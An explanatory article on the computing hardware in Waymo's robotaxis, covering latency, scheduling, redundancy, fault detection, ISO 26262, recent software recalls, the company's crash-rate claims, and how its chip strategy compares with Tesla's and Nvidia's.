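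For this reason, even tail latency is an incomplete measure of safety. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) operated Pony.ai's driverless test cars in several locations for three months and concluded that average, tail and maximum latency do not accurately reflect safety. A late cycle counts the same in all three measures whether the road is empty or a pedestrian is ahead.

Tail latency is still much better than average latency for comparing computers. MLCommons' *MLPerf Automotive*, an industry benchmark, ranks car computers by 99.9th-percentile latency on three perception tasks. At 10 cycles a second, one cycle in 1,000 comes every 100 seconds, so its results don't reflect delays rarer than that. Measuring rarer delays takes long tests. One of the benchmark's two tests uses 100,000 inputs, and only about ten of those would be among the slowest 1 in 10,000.

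### Why CPUs run late and what engineers can do

Programs often have to take turns on a CPU's cores. An ordinary operating system gives each a fair share of time, so the planner may have to wait while logging software compresses a video. Engineers can reserve some cores for only planning and control. If tasks must share a core, a real-time scheduler runs the more urgent one first. With fixed priorities, a more important task always interrupts a less important one. Another method, earliest deadline first, runs whichever task has the nearest deadline.

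*Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) reports that, in a simulated version of Autoware, fixed-priority and earliest-deadline-first scheduling both kept the worst delay from lidar data to collision estimate under 25 milliseconds, 63% less than with the default scheduler. The default also met the 100-millisecond deadline, so the benefit in this test was extra margin.

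Reserved cores still share the CPU's larger cache and its connection to main memory. If logging software fills the cache with video, the planner has to fetch its data from main memory again. The planner would lose 10 milliseconds if it made 100,000 extra fetches, one after another, at 100 nanoseconds each (both figures are assumptions). On many processors, engineers can set aside part of the cache for urgent tasks and limit how much memory bandwidth other tasks use.

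Interrupts are another cause. When a network card or storage drive needs the processor, it sends a signal that makes a core stop its current task. One interruption may last only microseconds, but a burst of them can delay a cycle. Engineers can direct the signals to cores that do no urgent work, or use a real-time version of Linux, which can run urgent tasks before most of the work an interrupt causes.

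Some CPUs combine fast cores with smaller ones that use less power. As an invented example, a planning task that takes 20 milliseconds on a fast core might take 35 if the operating system moves it to a small one. Engineers can prevent this by tying the task to a fast core or choosing a CPU whose cores are all the same.

A processor that gets too hot lowers its clock speed to prevent damage. ServeTheHome reports that the coolant in a Waymo car can be at 60 °C in the Phoenix summer, which leaves 45 degrees before a chip with a 105 °C limit has to slow down or stop. Better cooling helps prevent this, as does a fixed clock speed that the chip can sustain on the hottest day. Running at 3 gigahertz all the time instead of reaching 4.5 in good conditions could lengthen a task from 20 milliseconds to 30, which would raise the average time but make the task's timing predictable for the planner.

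Copying data to the GPU also takes time if the GPU has its own memory. A set of raw images, one from each of Waymo's 13 cameras, is about 330 megabytes under the earlier assumptions. Assuming the link carries 32 gigabytes a second, the transfer takes about 10 milliseconds, and longer if other data is using the link. A CPU and GPU that share memory can avoid this copy. If their memories are separate, engineers can send embeddings instead of images, or copy one piece of data while the GPU processes another.

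Shared memory in the hardware does not help if the software copies the data anyway. The 369 milliseconds that He and Shi measured was time spent moving data between programs on the same computer. Their replacement method cut the average time for passing a camera image between programs on a small Nvidia board from at least 3.4 milliseconds to 0.25. Giving it real-time priority cut the slowest transfer from 2.44 milliseconds to 0.30.

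None of these remedies guarantees that every cycle finishes on time. Yano and Azumi note that running times depend on the scene, the state of the hardware and what else is running, so the true worst case can exceed the slowest measured time plus a safety margin. They conclude that designers cannot rule out rare missed deadlines and need a fallback, such as an emergency stop. Zhang and colleagues also aim to limit the risk of missed deadlines, because enough hardware to prevent them all would cost too much in a mass-produced car.

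### AMD's case for identical cores and shared memory

AMD's *Uniform x86 Cores for Real-Time AI* (2026), a marketing post from July, presents the X100 embedded processor as a remedy for several of these problems. The post is about robots, and its main target is Intel's Core Ultra Series 3, which has different types of core. The argument has five premises:

1. Real-time AI systems usually miss deadlines because of small timing variations, and less often because they lack peak computing power.
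2. A robot senses, plans and acts in a continuous loop, so the variations build up.
3. In a CPU with several core types, a task's running time depends on which core it gets, because the cores differ in speed, cache and the width of their vector instructions.
4. Developers can tie tasks to particular cores or tune the code for each type, but this reduces flexibility and adds work and risk.
5. A separate GPU needs copies of the data, and the time these take varies with the load on the system.

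AMD concludes that such systems need identical CPU cores and a single memory shared by the CPU, GPU and neural-network accelerator, and the X100 has both.

There is good evidence that timing variation matters, but not that it is the usual cause of missed deadlines. DriveVA missed a 1.2-second deadline on every plan in Huang and colleagues' car because it was too slow. Delays also don't have to build up from one cycle to the next. Most of the earlier delay disappears if each cycle starts with the newest sensor data and discards older data, which is why the messaging system from He and Shi overwrites old frames.

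A designer who prefers mixed cores would reply that a car is much more predictable than a PC. Its engineers know in advance which programs will run, so they can permanently assign planning to a fast core and leave logging to the small cores, which can handle background work with less power. This reduces flexibility, but so does reserving cores on a chip with identical cores, which the engineers may need to do anyway.

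Identical cores do not guarantee consistent timing either. He and Shi's vehicle had an x86 Xeon server processor with fixed clock speeds and programs tied to particular cores, but the 99th-percentile latency was still twice the mean. AMD advertises that each X100 core can run two threads at once. This helps throughput but can make timing less predictable, because the threads compete for the same circuits. Engineers of real-time systems often switch this feature off.

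Data has to be copied to a separate GPU, but that GPU has its own memory bandwidth, so the CPU's logging can't slow it down by using the same memory. In Lin and colleagues' tests, object detection on a separate GPU took 11.2 milliseconds on average and 14.3 milliseconds at the 99.99th percentile, a far smaller spread than localization had on the CPU. The X100's CPU, GPU and accelerator share 273 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Which design responds sooner depends on how much data the software has to copy and how heavily it uses memory.

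AMD projects 2.1 times the multi-thread performance of the Intel chip and reports 1.3 times the memory throughput. These figures don't settle the matter because AMD gives no tail latency or count of missed deadlines. The Intel chip ran in a laptop at 30 watts, and AMD estimated some of its results for 45 watts. To compare the chips convincingly, testers would run the same robot software on both for hours under a heavy load, with tasks tied to suitable cores, and report how often each missed a deadline.

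Identical cores could still be convenient for Waymo, because its engineers would have fewer combinations of task and core to test. The argument for shared memory matters less, because Waymo's ASICs have their own memory and connect to the host over PCIe and Ethernet, so some data has to cross those links whichever CPU Waymo buys. The companies have not said whether timing influenced the choice of AMD.

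## Redundancy and what a chip can do for safety

The onboard computer has to keep the car safe even when part of the computer fails completely. Waymo compares its design to "two independent engines". The computer's two halves normally run together as one unit, and if one develops a fault, the other takes over.

### Two halves that share the work

A twin-engine airliner is a good comparison because it uses both engines throughout the flight and can stay in the air on either. But pilots who lose an engine usually land at the nearest suitable airport instead of flying on to their destination.

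A robotaxi that loses half its computer can also either stop or carry on. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it reaches a safe state after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps doing its job. For a car, the safe state is standing still, preferably at the kerb. Even a fail-safe robotaxi has to keep driving briefly after the fault, and it needs a working computer to find a gap and pull over. Waymo says the other half "seamlessly takes over", which could mean that the car pulls over within a minute or that it finishes the ride.

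If one half fails, the other may not be able to do everything the two did together. Suppose each half is normally busy 70% of the time. Their combined work is 140% of what one half can do, so the remaining half could complete only about 71% of it. It could do all the work only if each half were normally busy no more than 50% of the time, which would leave a lot of expensive hardware idle.

If one half fails, the other can drop some work harmlessly, such as most of the logging. It might also process fewer images per second or run smaller neural networks. If it kept doing all the driving work, it would respond later. A cycle that takes 60 milliseconds when the halves split the work evenly would take 120 on one half, exceeding the usual 100-millisecond deadline.

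Driving more slowly can make up for this. At 30 mph, an extra 60 milliseconds adds 80 centimetres to the stopping distance, but slowing to 25 mph shortens the braking distance by almost 4 metres. Slowing down helps less if the half still working has lost its connection to some of the sensors. Waymo hasn't said whether each half connects to all of them.

### How often both halves fail

Assume that each half fails once in 10,000 hours and that the car needs one minute to stop. Either half can fail first, so a first failure occurs 2 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. The chance that the other half also fails during the next minute is 10⁻⁴ ÷ 60, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two gives the rate of double failures:

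2 × 10⁻⁴ × 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. If 1% of each half's failures have a cause that disables both halves at once, these common-cause failures occur 1% × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ times an hour, about 3,000 times as often as independent double failures.

The table applies these rates to a fleet of 4,488 cars that each drive 12 hours a day, for a total of about 20 million hours a year. It also includes cars that keep driving after the first failure.

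| Event | Rate per hour of driving | In the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One half fails | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 times a day |
| Other half fails during a one-minute stop | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Once in 150 years |
| Other half fails during a 30-minute drive to the depot | 10⁻⁸ | Once in 5 years |
| Other half fails during the next 6 hours | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 times a year |
| One cause disables both halves | 10⁻⁶ | 20 times a year |

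With 11 failures a day, Waymo would have a practical reason not to leave every affected car at the roadside. Driving to the depot on one half of the computer raises the risk of an independent double failure 30-fold, but the total risk barely changes because common-cause failures are still 100 times as frequent as independent double failures. The stronger objection to driving on is that the car has less computing power for the whole trip.

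By this arithmetic, a pair of computers that share the work is also safer than a main computer with an idle spare, because the spare can fail without anyone knowing. If engineers test the spare every 360 driving hours, about once a month, it has on average a 1.8% chance of having failed by the time the car needs it. The car would then lose both computers 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is higher than the common-cause rate. When both computers are always in use, a failure in either usually shows up at once.

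### What can disable both halves

If the two halves contain the same AMD processor, they share any error in its design. A rare sequence of instructions that freezes one could freeze the other. Two different processors would reduce this risk, but Waymo would have to test its software on both, and small differences in rounding could make the halves compute different paths. Identical processors are probably the better choice if the maker has already found most design errors through wide use. Wear is less of a problem because two chips of the same age rarely fail in the same minute.

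Shared software is probably a bigger risk. Suppose an unusual lidar reading crashes the perception program on one half. The other half takes over, receives the same reading and crashes too. Restarting doesn't help if the reading hasn't changed. A separate fallback program can avoid this, especially if it is much simpler and only has to bring the car to a stop.

If both halves share one voltage converter, its failure turns them both off within milliseconds. Separate converters, wiring and backup batteries would prevent that, though a crash could still damage two cables that run side by side.

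Cooling faults develop more slowly. If the pump stops while three litres of coolant surround a one-kilowatt computer, the coolant warms by about 5 °C a minute. If the coolant starts at 60 °C and the chips are 20 degrees hotter, the chips take about five minutes to reach 105 °C. Both halves would overheat, but a temperature sensor would give the car ample time to stop first. The share of common-cause failures therefore matters less than the share that leave the car no time to react.

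Waymo has not published how it divides power and cooling between the halves, so outsiders can't judge how independent its "independent engines" are.

### Errors that go unnoticed

One half can take over only if the car detects that the other has failed. A frozen processor is easy to detect because it stops sending its regular signals, but one that keeps running and calculates a wrong number is harder to detect.

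A silent error is a wrong result that the chip does not report. For example, a cyclist's distance of 30 metres is 00011110 in eight binary digits, or bits. If the second bit from the left flips, the distance becomes 94 metres, which is plausible enough that the planning software may not reject it. Particles from cosmic rays can flip bits even in a healthy chip, and a manufacturing defect can make a core miscalculate repeatedly, sometimes only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures.

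Engineers at Google reported in 2021 that they had found a few such cores per several thousand machines in large data centres. The same year, engineers at Meta described a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. Servers have many cores, so these findings don't give a rate for cars, but they show that a processor can pass the factory's tests and still make such mistakes.

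Error-correcting memory, or ECC, protects stored numbers by adding check bits. A small version stores four data bits and three check bits in positions 1 to 7. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even.

| Check | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

If the bit in position 5 flips, checks 1 and 4 fail. Their sum, 5, is the position of the bad bit, and the memory flips it back. Computers commonly add eight check bits to every 64 data bits, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. But ECC can't catch a miscalculation, so if the processor works out 94 instead of 30, the memory will store 94 without detecting an error.

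Lockstep catches many of those errors. Two cores run the same instructions on the same data, often a few clock cycles apart so that a brief voltage dip doesn't affect both at the same step. A circuit compares their outputs, and a mismatch means at least one core is wrong. The pair can flag the error, but the comparison doesn't identify which core is wrong, so continuing with the right answer requires a third core and a majority vote, or another computer that takes over.

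Lockstep uses two cores to do the work of one. It also doesn't catch software bugs, because both cores run the same faulty program and get the same result. Waymo could instead compare the results of its two halves, but only for work that both of them do. The more work they duplicate for checking, the less capacity they have for dividing other work between them.

### What ISO 26262 asks of hardware

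ISO 26262 is the international standard for faults in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers using it rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and whether people could still avoid the harm. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct its steering, which pushes many of its functions towards D.

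For hardware, the standard gives these targets:

| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of faults that could cause the hazard directly | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Coverage of hidden faults that become dangerous with a second one | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Dangerous random hardware failures per hour | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Below 10⁻⁸ |

ECC and lockstep help meet the first two targets. The last target applies to the complete function, such as braking, not to a single chip. In the earlier example, the rate of independent double failures, 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, would be well within the ASIL D limit. The common-cause rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour would be 100 times too high if every such failure were dangerous. To meet the limit with the same processors, engineers would have to cut common causes from 1% of failures to 0.01%, or make sure a separate brake controller could still stop the car.

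The standard also allows two elements developed to ASIL B to share an ASIL D requirement if engineers can show that the elements are independent enough. The failure limit stays at the ASIL D level. A pair of processors developed to ASIL B can therefore be acceptable, but only if the engineers have dealt with power faults, software faults and anything else that could disable both.

### What AMD has published about its chips

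AMD makes its strongest safety claims for the Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, an adaptive chip with Arm cores. In a brief for carmakers, AMD lists the chip's processors as certified to ASIL D when they run in lockstep, and says this removes the need for separate safety microcontrollers. In a brief for industrial customers, AMD lists ASIL D only as a target for those processors, and ASIL B as the target for the GPU, the image processor and the AI engines that run neural networks. The two documents may date from different stages of certification. The chip also supports ECC memory.

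The chip has up to eight larger Arm cores and ten smaller ones for real-time tasks. eeNews Europe's *AMD moves to monolithic 6nm FPGA for edge AI automotive* says the larger cores can work in lockstep pairs, so running all eight that way would leave the computing power of four. AMD's *Driving the Future of Automotive Systems* advertises ISO 26262 certification for its adaptive chips generally, and no recalls among more than 200 million automotive devices. The lack of recalls is reassuring about manufacturing but doesn't show how often the chips made calculation errors.

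The Waymo agreement includes x86 processors, but the published claims for those are weaker. The AEC-Q100 stress tests for AMD's automotive P100 models show whether a chip survives, not whether it detects its own errors. StorageReview's *AMD Introduces Ryzen AI Embedded P100 and X100 Series for Edge Inference* calls the P100's architecture "ASIL-B-capable", which means that a carmaker could use the design in an ASIL B system but doesn't imply that anyone has certified one. The article also explains that the architecture can run several operating systems in isolated partitions. This isolation should prevent a crash in the entertainment system from stopping a more important program.

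An ASIL B processor isn't necessarily a bad choice for a robotaxi. Waymo could use a fast x86 chip for planning and a smaller lockstep processor to check its commands, for example by rejecting a path that crosses an obstacle the lidar has detected. But the AMD models haven't been named, so it isn't known whether the chips in Waymo's cars have any of these properties.

### Wrong decisions by working computers

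A car can be dangerous without any hardware fault, as Waymo's recall over construction zones shows. Waymo describes 13 events in its filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

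Waymo told the regulator that its cars could enter these zones at speed because they failed to recognize them (a perception error), gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning error), or both. The remedy for all 3,871 recalled vehicles was new software that recognizes the zones better, ranks the hazards differently and slows the car when it may be in a zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance.

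The filing lists no faulty part, and its field for the cause is blank. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, lists the recall under self-driving software. The pattern of events also fits a software problem, because a confusing set of signs or cones would affect every car that met it. Random hardware faults would be unlikely to affect five cars in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another.

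Redundancy would not have helped, because two working halves with the same software would make the same wrong choice. Lockstep cores and ECC would not catch it either, since they detect hardware errors. The Next Web made a similar point about Waymo's own chip in August, writing that faster processing of sensor data doesn't fix a later decision. A faster processor might let Waymo run a larger network that is better at recognizing cones. But in this case Waymo changed the software on the existing computers, which suggests that computing power was not the main problem.

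A software update can spread a correction quickly. Waymo began the update on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. The same process could spread a new error to every car, and to both halves of each computer, which is another reason to test updates on a few vehicles first. The June update did not end Waymo's trouble with work zones, and California barred it from freeways over that problem in November.

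An earlier recall shows even more clearly that a car can detect a hazard and still plan the wrong response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards like this one, in which the equipment works as built but the design isn't good enough for the situation.

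### The claim of "up to 20 times safer"

Mitchell reported that the safety claim in the December announcement covers only serious-injury crashes in the areas where Waymo operates. The data come from Waymo's Safety Impact Hub, which covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8%. Those figures imply about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers, which is a factor of 19, or 20 if the reduction is rounded to 95%.

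The estimate is based on only three serious crashes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to about 90 times safer, allowing only for chance and treating the human rate as exact. One more serious crash would have cut the estimate from 19 to 14.5. The hub also marks a crash as unknown if Waymo can't obtain the police report in time, so even a couple of such cases could affect the estimate. "Up to" is an odd way to express this uncertainty, because 20 is close to the central estimate, not the maximum.

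The human figures cover all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which is sensible because crash rates vary greatly within a city. It has no suitable data to adjust for the time of day. The comparison also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which is fair because robotaxis share the streets with them, but the factor would probably be smaller against sober, attentive drivers.

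Waymo's advantage is also smaller for less severe crashes. The hub reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a factor of between five and six, based on roughly 180 crashes instead of three. Waymo raises the human rate in this category because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be 74%. Waymo doesn't apply a similar correction to the serious-injury figure.

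Peer reviewers have checked the method, but on older data. Waymo's researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, it found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, again from a small number of events.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo must report even very minor contacts, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept the 64 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including all doubtful cases.

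Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 81% for injury crashes. Seven of the 64 crashes had an unknown injury level, but if all seven caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%. The result was weaker in San Francisco, where Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin, where it was 3% higher but based on very few crashes.

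Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody aboard, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that its cars also have far fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates, which happens whether or not anyone is aboard.

The IIHS study is a preprint that relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, so it isn't a full audit. But it independently supports the claim that Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers, so The Next Web's remark in August that no outside body had audited Waymo's safety data sounds more negative than the evidence warrants. The institute's president calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Neither he nor the study confirms a factor of 20, which the study had too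 few serious crashes to test.

### Why the claim isn't evidence about AMD

Waymo's hub combines data from cars with different computers, sensors and software releases, and it doesn't compare cars that differ only in their processors. The data end five months before the December agreement, and the companies haven't said which of the cars, if any, contained AMD processors. Even if all of them did, the crash rate would reflect the whole Waymo Driver, including its sensors and its compliance with speed limits.

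Waymo could make that comparison by putting a new AMD processor in half its fleet and leaving everything else the same, but crashes are too rare for a quick result. At its present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need about 1,400 such crashes in each group, or 2 billion miles per group, to detect a 10% difference reliably. With the whole fleet covering 6 million miles a week, that would take more than 13 years.

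Engineers can learn much more about a processor on a test bench. They can flip bits, cut the power to one half of the computer and overheat the coolant, then count how many faults the computer misses and measure how long the other half takes to take over. Neither company has published such results for the AMD chips in Waymo's cars.

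## Designing chips, buying chips or buying a complete system

Waymo designs some of the chips in its onboard computer and buys others. A company can also design the main driving chip itself, as Tesla does, or buy a complete driving computer from Nvidia.

| | Tesla | Users of Nvidia's Drive computers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer of the main chips | Tesla | Nvidia | Waymo and its suppliers |
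| Hardware in late 2026 | AI4 | Drive AGX Thor | Sixth-generation computer with Waymo's ASIC |
| Status | In current cars, with no settled successor | Mostly development and testing | Paid driverless rides |

### Tesla's own chip

The best argument for designing the main chip is that the savings grow with the number of cars. Tesla delivered about 1.6 million cars in 2025, so even a small saving per car would soon cover the cost of the design. Its engineers can also leave out anything that Tesla's neural networks don't need, while a chipmaker that sells to many carmakers has to include features for all of them.

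*Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company's next major chip, AI5, could deliver two to three times Nvidia's performance per watt at around 10% of the cost. Part of that difference in cost would be Nvidia's profit. Nvidia's gross margin as a company is roughly 75%, and at that margin a chip that sells for $1,000 costs $250 to make. Tesla would have to make an equivalent for $100. That seems optimistic for a chip with about 96 gigabytes of memory at 2026 prices, unless Musk was leaving out the memory.

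AI5 is not going into Tesla's cars for now. Musk wrote on 22 November that it was going into Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that cars would stay with AI4 (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*). He considers AI4 good enough for "superhuman driving". AI5 has about ten times AI4's raw computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla’s AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4’s Raw*, and Tesla will also use it to train neural networks.

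Tesla had planned a smaller upgrade for its cars, called AI4.5. On 2 December, the day after Waymo and AMD announced their agreement, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had abandoned the upgrade. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Tesla has not confirmed it.

Tesla reportedly scrapped its AI4.5 chip because it lacked memory bandwidth. Faisal (2026), in *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*, writes that Musk first described AI4.5 as having roughly twice AI4's memory but only about 10% more computing power and bandwidth. A neural network that filled the larger memory would therefore take about 1.8 times as long to read as one that filled AI4's. In November Musk cut the planned memory from 32 gigabytes per chip to 24 because of the price of memory, and said that limited bandwidth made 32 hard to use anyway. Tesla had also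 switched to LPDDR5X, the low-power memory used in phones, to save energy, and the chip then reportedly couldn't move data fast enough.

Tesla is now considering AI5 and its successor, AI6, for cars, but it can't simply swap them in for a car chip because it designed both mainly for robots and data centres. The existing versions use enough power to reduce a car's range, so engineers are looking at simpler ones. The chips may also need extra safeguards to work reliably in a car, according to IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report.

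A company that designs its own main chip has nobody else to turn to when the design fails. Companies that buy chips also run a risk, because the supplier may cancel a chip they planned to use. In 2022 Nvidia dropped a planned car chip called Atlan in favour of Thor, and any carmaker that had planned around Atlan had to adjust.

### Nvidia's complete computer

Nvidia sells the parts of a driving system in layers. Thor is the computer, and Hyperion is a reference design that combines such computers with sensors. Potter writes in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that a carmaker can run Nvidia's driving software, Alpamayo Stack, on Hyperion or write its own.

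Buying a complete system suits a company that wants to start with a few cars and doesn't employ chip designers. Nvidia spreads its development costs over all its customers, supplies programming tools and safety tests, and does much of the work of getting the computer and sensors to work together. But the buyer pays for Nvidia's profit as well as its engineering, and competitors can buy the same computer.

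Nvidia calls Hyperion "level 4-ready" (Davison, 2026, *Nvidia Drive Hyperion aims to power a robotaxi-ready world*). A level 4 car drives itself without a person standing by, but only in certain places and conditions. "Ready" refers to the hardware, which still needs software that can drive at that level.

Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, shows the difference. In September 2026 it announced a plan for at least 25,000 driverless Lucid cars in Europe. The cars would use Hyperion, but nobody said who would write the driving software. A month later Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo software, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026). If regulators approve, the first cars are due to start collecting data in Madrid in 2027, initially without riders. The planned fleet is more than five times the size of Waymo's, but Bolt and Nvidia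 still have to adapt the software to European roads and test it.

凤凰网科技's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) lists Mercedes-Benz, Volvo, Volkswagen's van division and the freight company Einride among the other companies using Nvidia's Hyperion. Volkswagen wants its ID. Buzz van to support several companies' driving systems on the same hardware. Nvidia has also released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model with 2 billion weights, which should run on Thor at the usual target of ten driving cycles a second. As of October, none of the European projects was a full commercial service.

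An American project is closer to carrying the public. Nuro, which chose Thor for its driving system in 2024, has begun testing Lucid robotaxis for Uber in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) says employees will ride first and the public will follow in early 2027. Nuro writes its own driving software, so it buys the computer but not a complete system.

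### Waymo's path from Intel to seven suppliers

Waymo's mixture of chips makes sense if only some of its needs are unusual. Few other companies have to process raw data from so many cameras, lidars and radars at once, so a chip for that job is hard to buy. Plenty of companies need a fast CPU, and AMD can spread the cost of designing one over millions of customers. But Waymo then has to make chips from several companies work together and move data between them.

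Waymo began by buying parts from other companies. In September 2017, Intel announced that it had worked with Waymo on the computer for the Chrysler Pacifica minivans. Intel's technology handled sensor processing, general computing and communications, and reportedly included Xeon server processors. Xeons are x86 chips, so Waymo's engineers were probably writing driving software for x86 nine years before the AMD agreement.

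The Jaguars that followed used server-grade CPUs and GPUs, and the sixth generation added Waymo's own ASIC. In August 2026 Waymo described this change as "evolving from off-the-shelf components to custom systems" and said the ASIC was one of several custom parts in development.

Waymo named seven suppliers in the same post but didn't match them to parts. This table combines the list with what else is public:

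| Supplier | Main relevant products | Role in Waymo's computer |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | CPUs, GPUs, programmable chips | Embedded processors, including x86; models undisclosed |
| Nvidia | GPUs, complete car computers | Undisclosed; probably GPUs |
| TSMC | Manufacturing of other companies' chips | Makes the ASIC |
| Socionext | Design of custom chips for other companies | Undisclosed; probably helped to design the ASIC |
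| Micron | Memory and storage | Undisclosed; probably memory |
| Samsung | Memory, storage, chip manufacturing | Undisclosed; probably memory or storage |
| Sandisk | Storage | Undisclosed; almost certainly storage |

The Next Web named Socionext, a Japanese company, as the kind of partner that lets a customer have its own chip without building a chip division. Typically, the customer specifies the chip and designs the circuits it cares about most, and the partner adds standard circuits, works out the physical layout and arranges production. If Waymo divided the work this way, it could have spent much less on the ASIC than a company that does everything itself.

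Intel is not among the seven partners Waymo named. Waymo introduced them with the words "partners like", so the list may be incomplete and Intel could still supply something, but it would be odd for Waymo to leave out the maker of the main CPUs.

### When an in-house chip pays for itself

Designing a chip is a large cost that a company pays once. It pays engineers, licenses circuits from other companies, and buys masks, the templates a factory uses to print the chip. If the finished chip is cheaper than the parts it replaces, each car then recovers a little of the money:

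vehicles needed = development cost ÷ saving per vehicle

Assuming a chip of its own would cost $200 million to develop and save $2,000 per vehicle, Waymo would need to build 100,000 vehicles to recover that cost. Its fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November, many of them older Jaguars without the sixth-generation computer. Even if all of them had the chip, the development cost would be about $44,600 per vehicle.

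The chip looks more reasonable if the Mesa factory reaches its planned output, which is tens of thousands of vehicles a year according to Webull. Waymo would reach 100,000 vehicles in five years at 20,000 a year, or in two years at 50,000 a year. It would take 67 years at the fleet's recent growth of about 1,500 vehicles a year.

A chip also has to pay for itself before a newer one replaces it. Waymo introduced its fifth-generation system in 2020, and its sixth began driverless trips in 2026. If the next generation also takes six years, Waymo needs to build an average of almost 17,000 vehicles a year. If Waymo saves $40 million a year, recovering $200 million takes five years without interest. At 10% annual interest, it takes a little over seven years and about 145,000 vehicles.

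The result is very sensitive to the two assumed numbers:

| Development cost | Saving of $500 | Saving of $2,000 | Saving of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 200,000 vehicles | 50,000 vehicles | 20,000 vehicles |
| $200 million | 400,000 vehicles | 100,000 vehicles | 40,000 vehicles |
| $500 million | 1,000,000 vehicles | 250,000 vehicles | 100,000 vehicles |

The $200 million figure could be too low. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a large 5-nanometre chip costs more than $500 million, including software. Waymo's ASIC probably cost less than that, because it is fairly small and contains circuits from other companies.

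The saving of $2,000 is harder to check. GRYOnline.pl's *Elon Musk przyznał, że koszt produkcji komputerów Tesli wzrósł o 100%* puts the cost of Tesla's entire AI4 computer at $1,300, up from $650. If those numbers are right, Waymo would have to save more on one part of its computer than Tesla spends on its entire computer. But 东方财富网's *马斯克称车用AI4芯片成本翻番 下一代AI5芯片不会应用于特斯拉车辆* (2026) says that Musk gave no dollar figure, so these are someone else's estimates. Waymo's computer is also much larger than Tesla's and might otherwise need several expensive GPUs for sensor processing. If an in-house chip cost 10% as much as the parts it replaced, as Musk hopes for AI5, those parts would need to cost about $2,200 per car to save $2,000, which is possible in a computer with two halves.

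At 1.6 million cars a year, Tesla would reach 100,000 in a little over three weeks. It could recover $200 million spent on a chip in one year by saving only $125 per car. For Kodiak, which has 35 driverless trucks, the same chip would cost $5.7 million per truck. AMD says that buying standard EPYC processors lets Kodiak concentrate its resources on building the trucks' driving platform.

These sums matter when deciding whether to start a chip, and Waymo made that decision years ago. Dropping the ASIC now wouldn't recover the development money, so for the next car Waymo only has to compare the cost of making another ASIC with the price of the alternatives.

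### Reasons other than cost

For a robotaxi, a $2,000 saving on hardware is small. Waymo's 4,000 vehicles make 500,000 paid trips a week, or 125 each. At an assumed $20 per trip, each vehicle takes in $2,500 a week. A chip that kept a car in service for one extra week over its whole life would therefore earn more in fares than the assumed saving, though those fares also have to cover the car's running costs.

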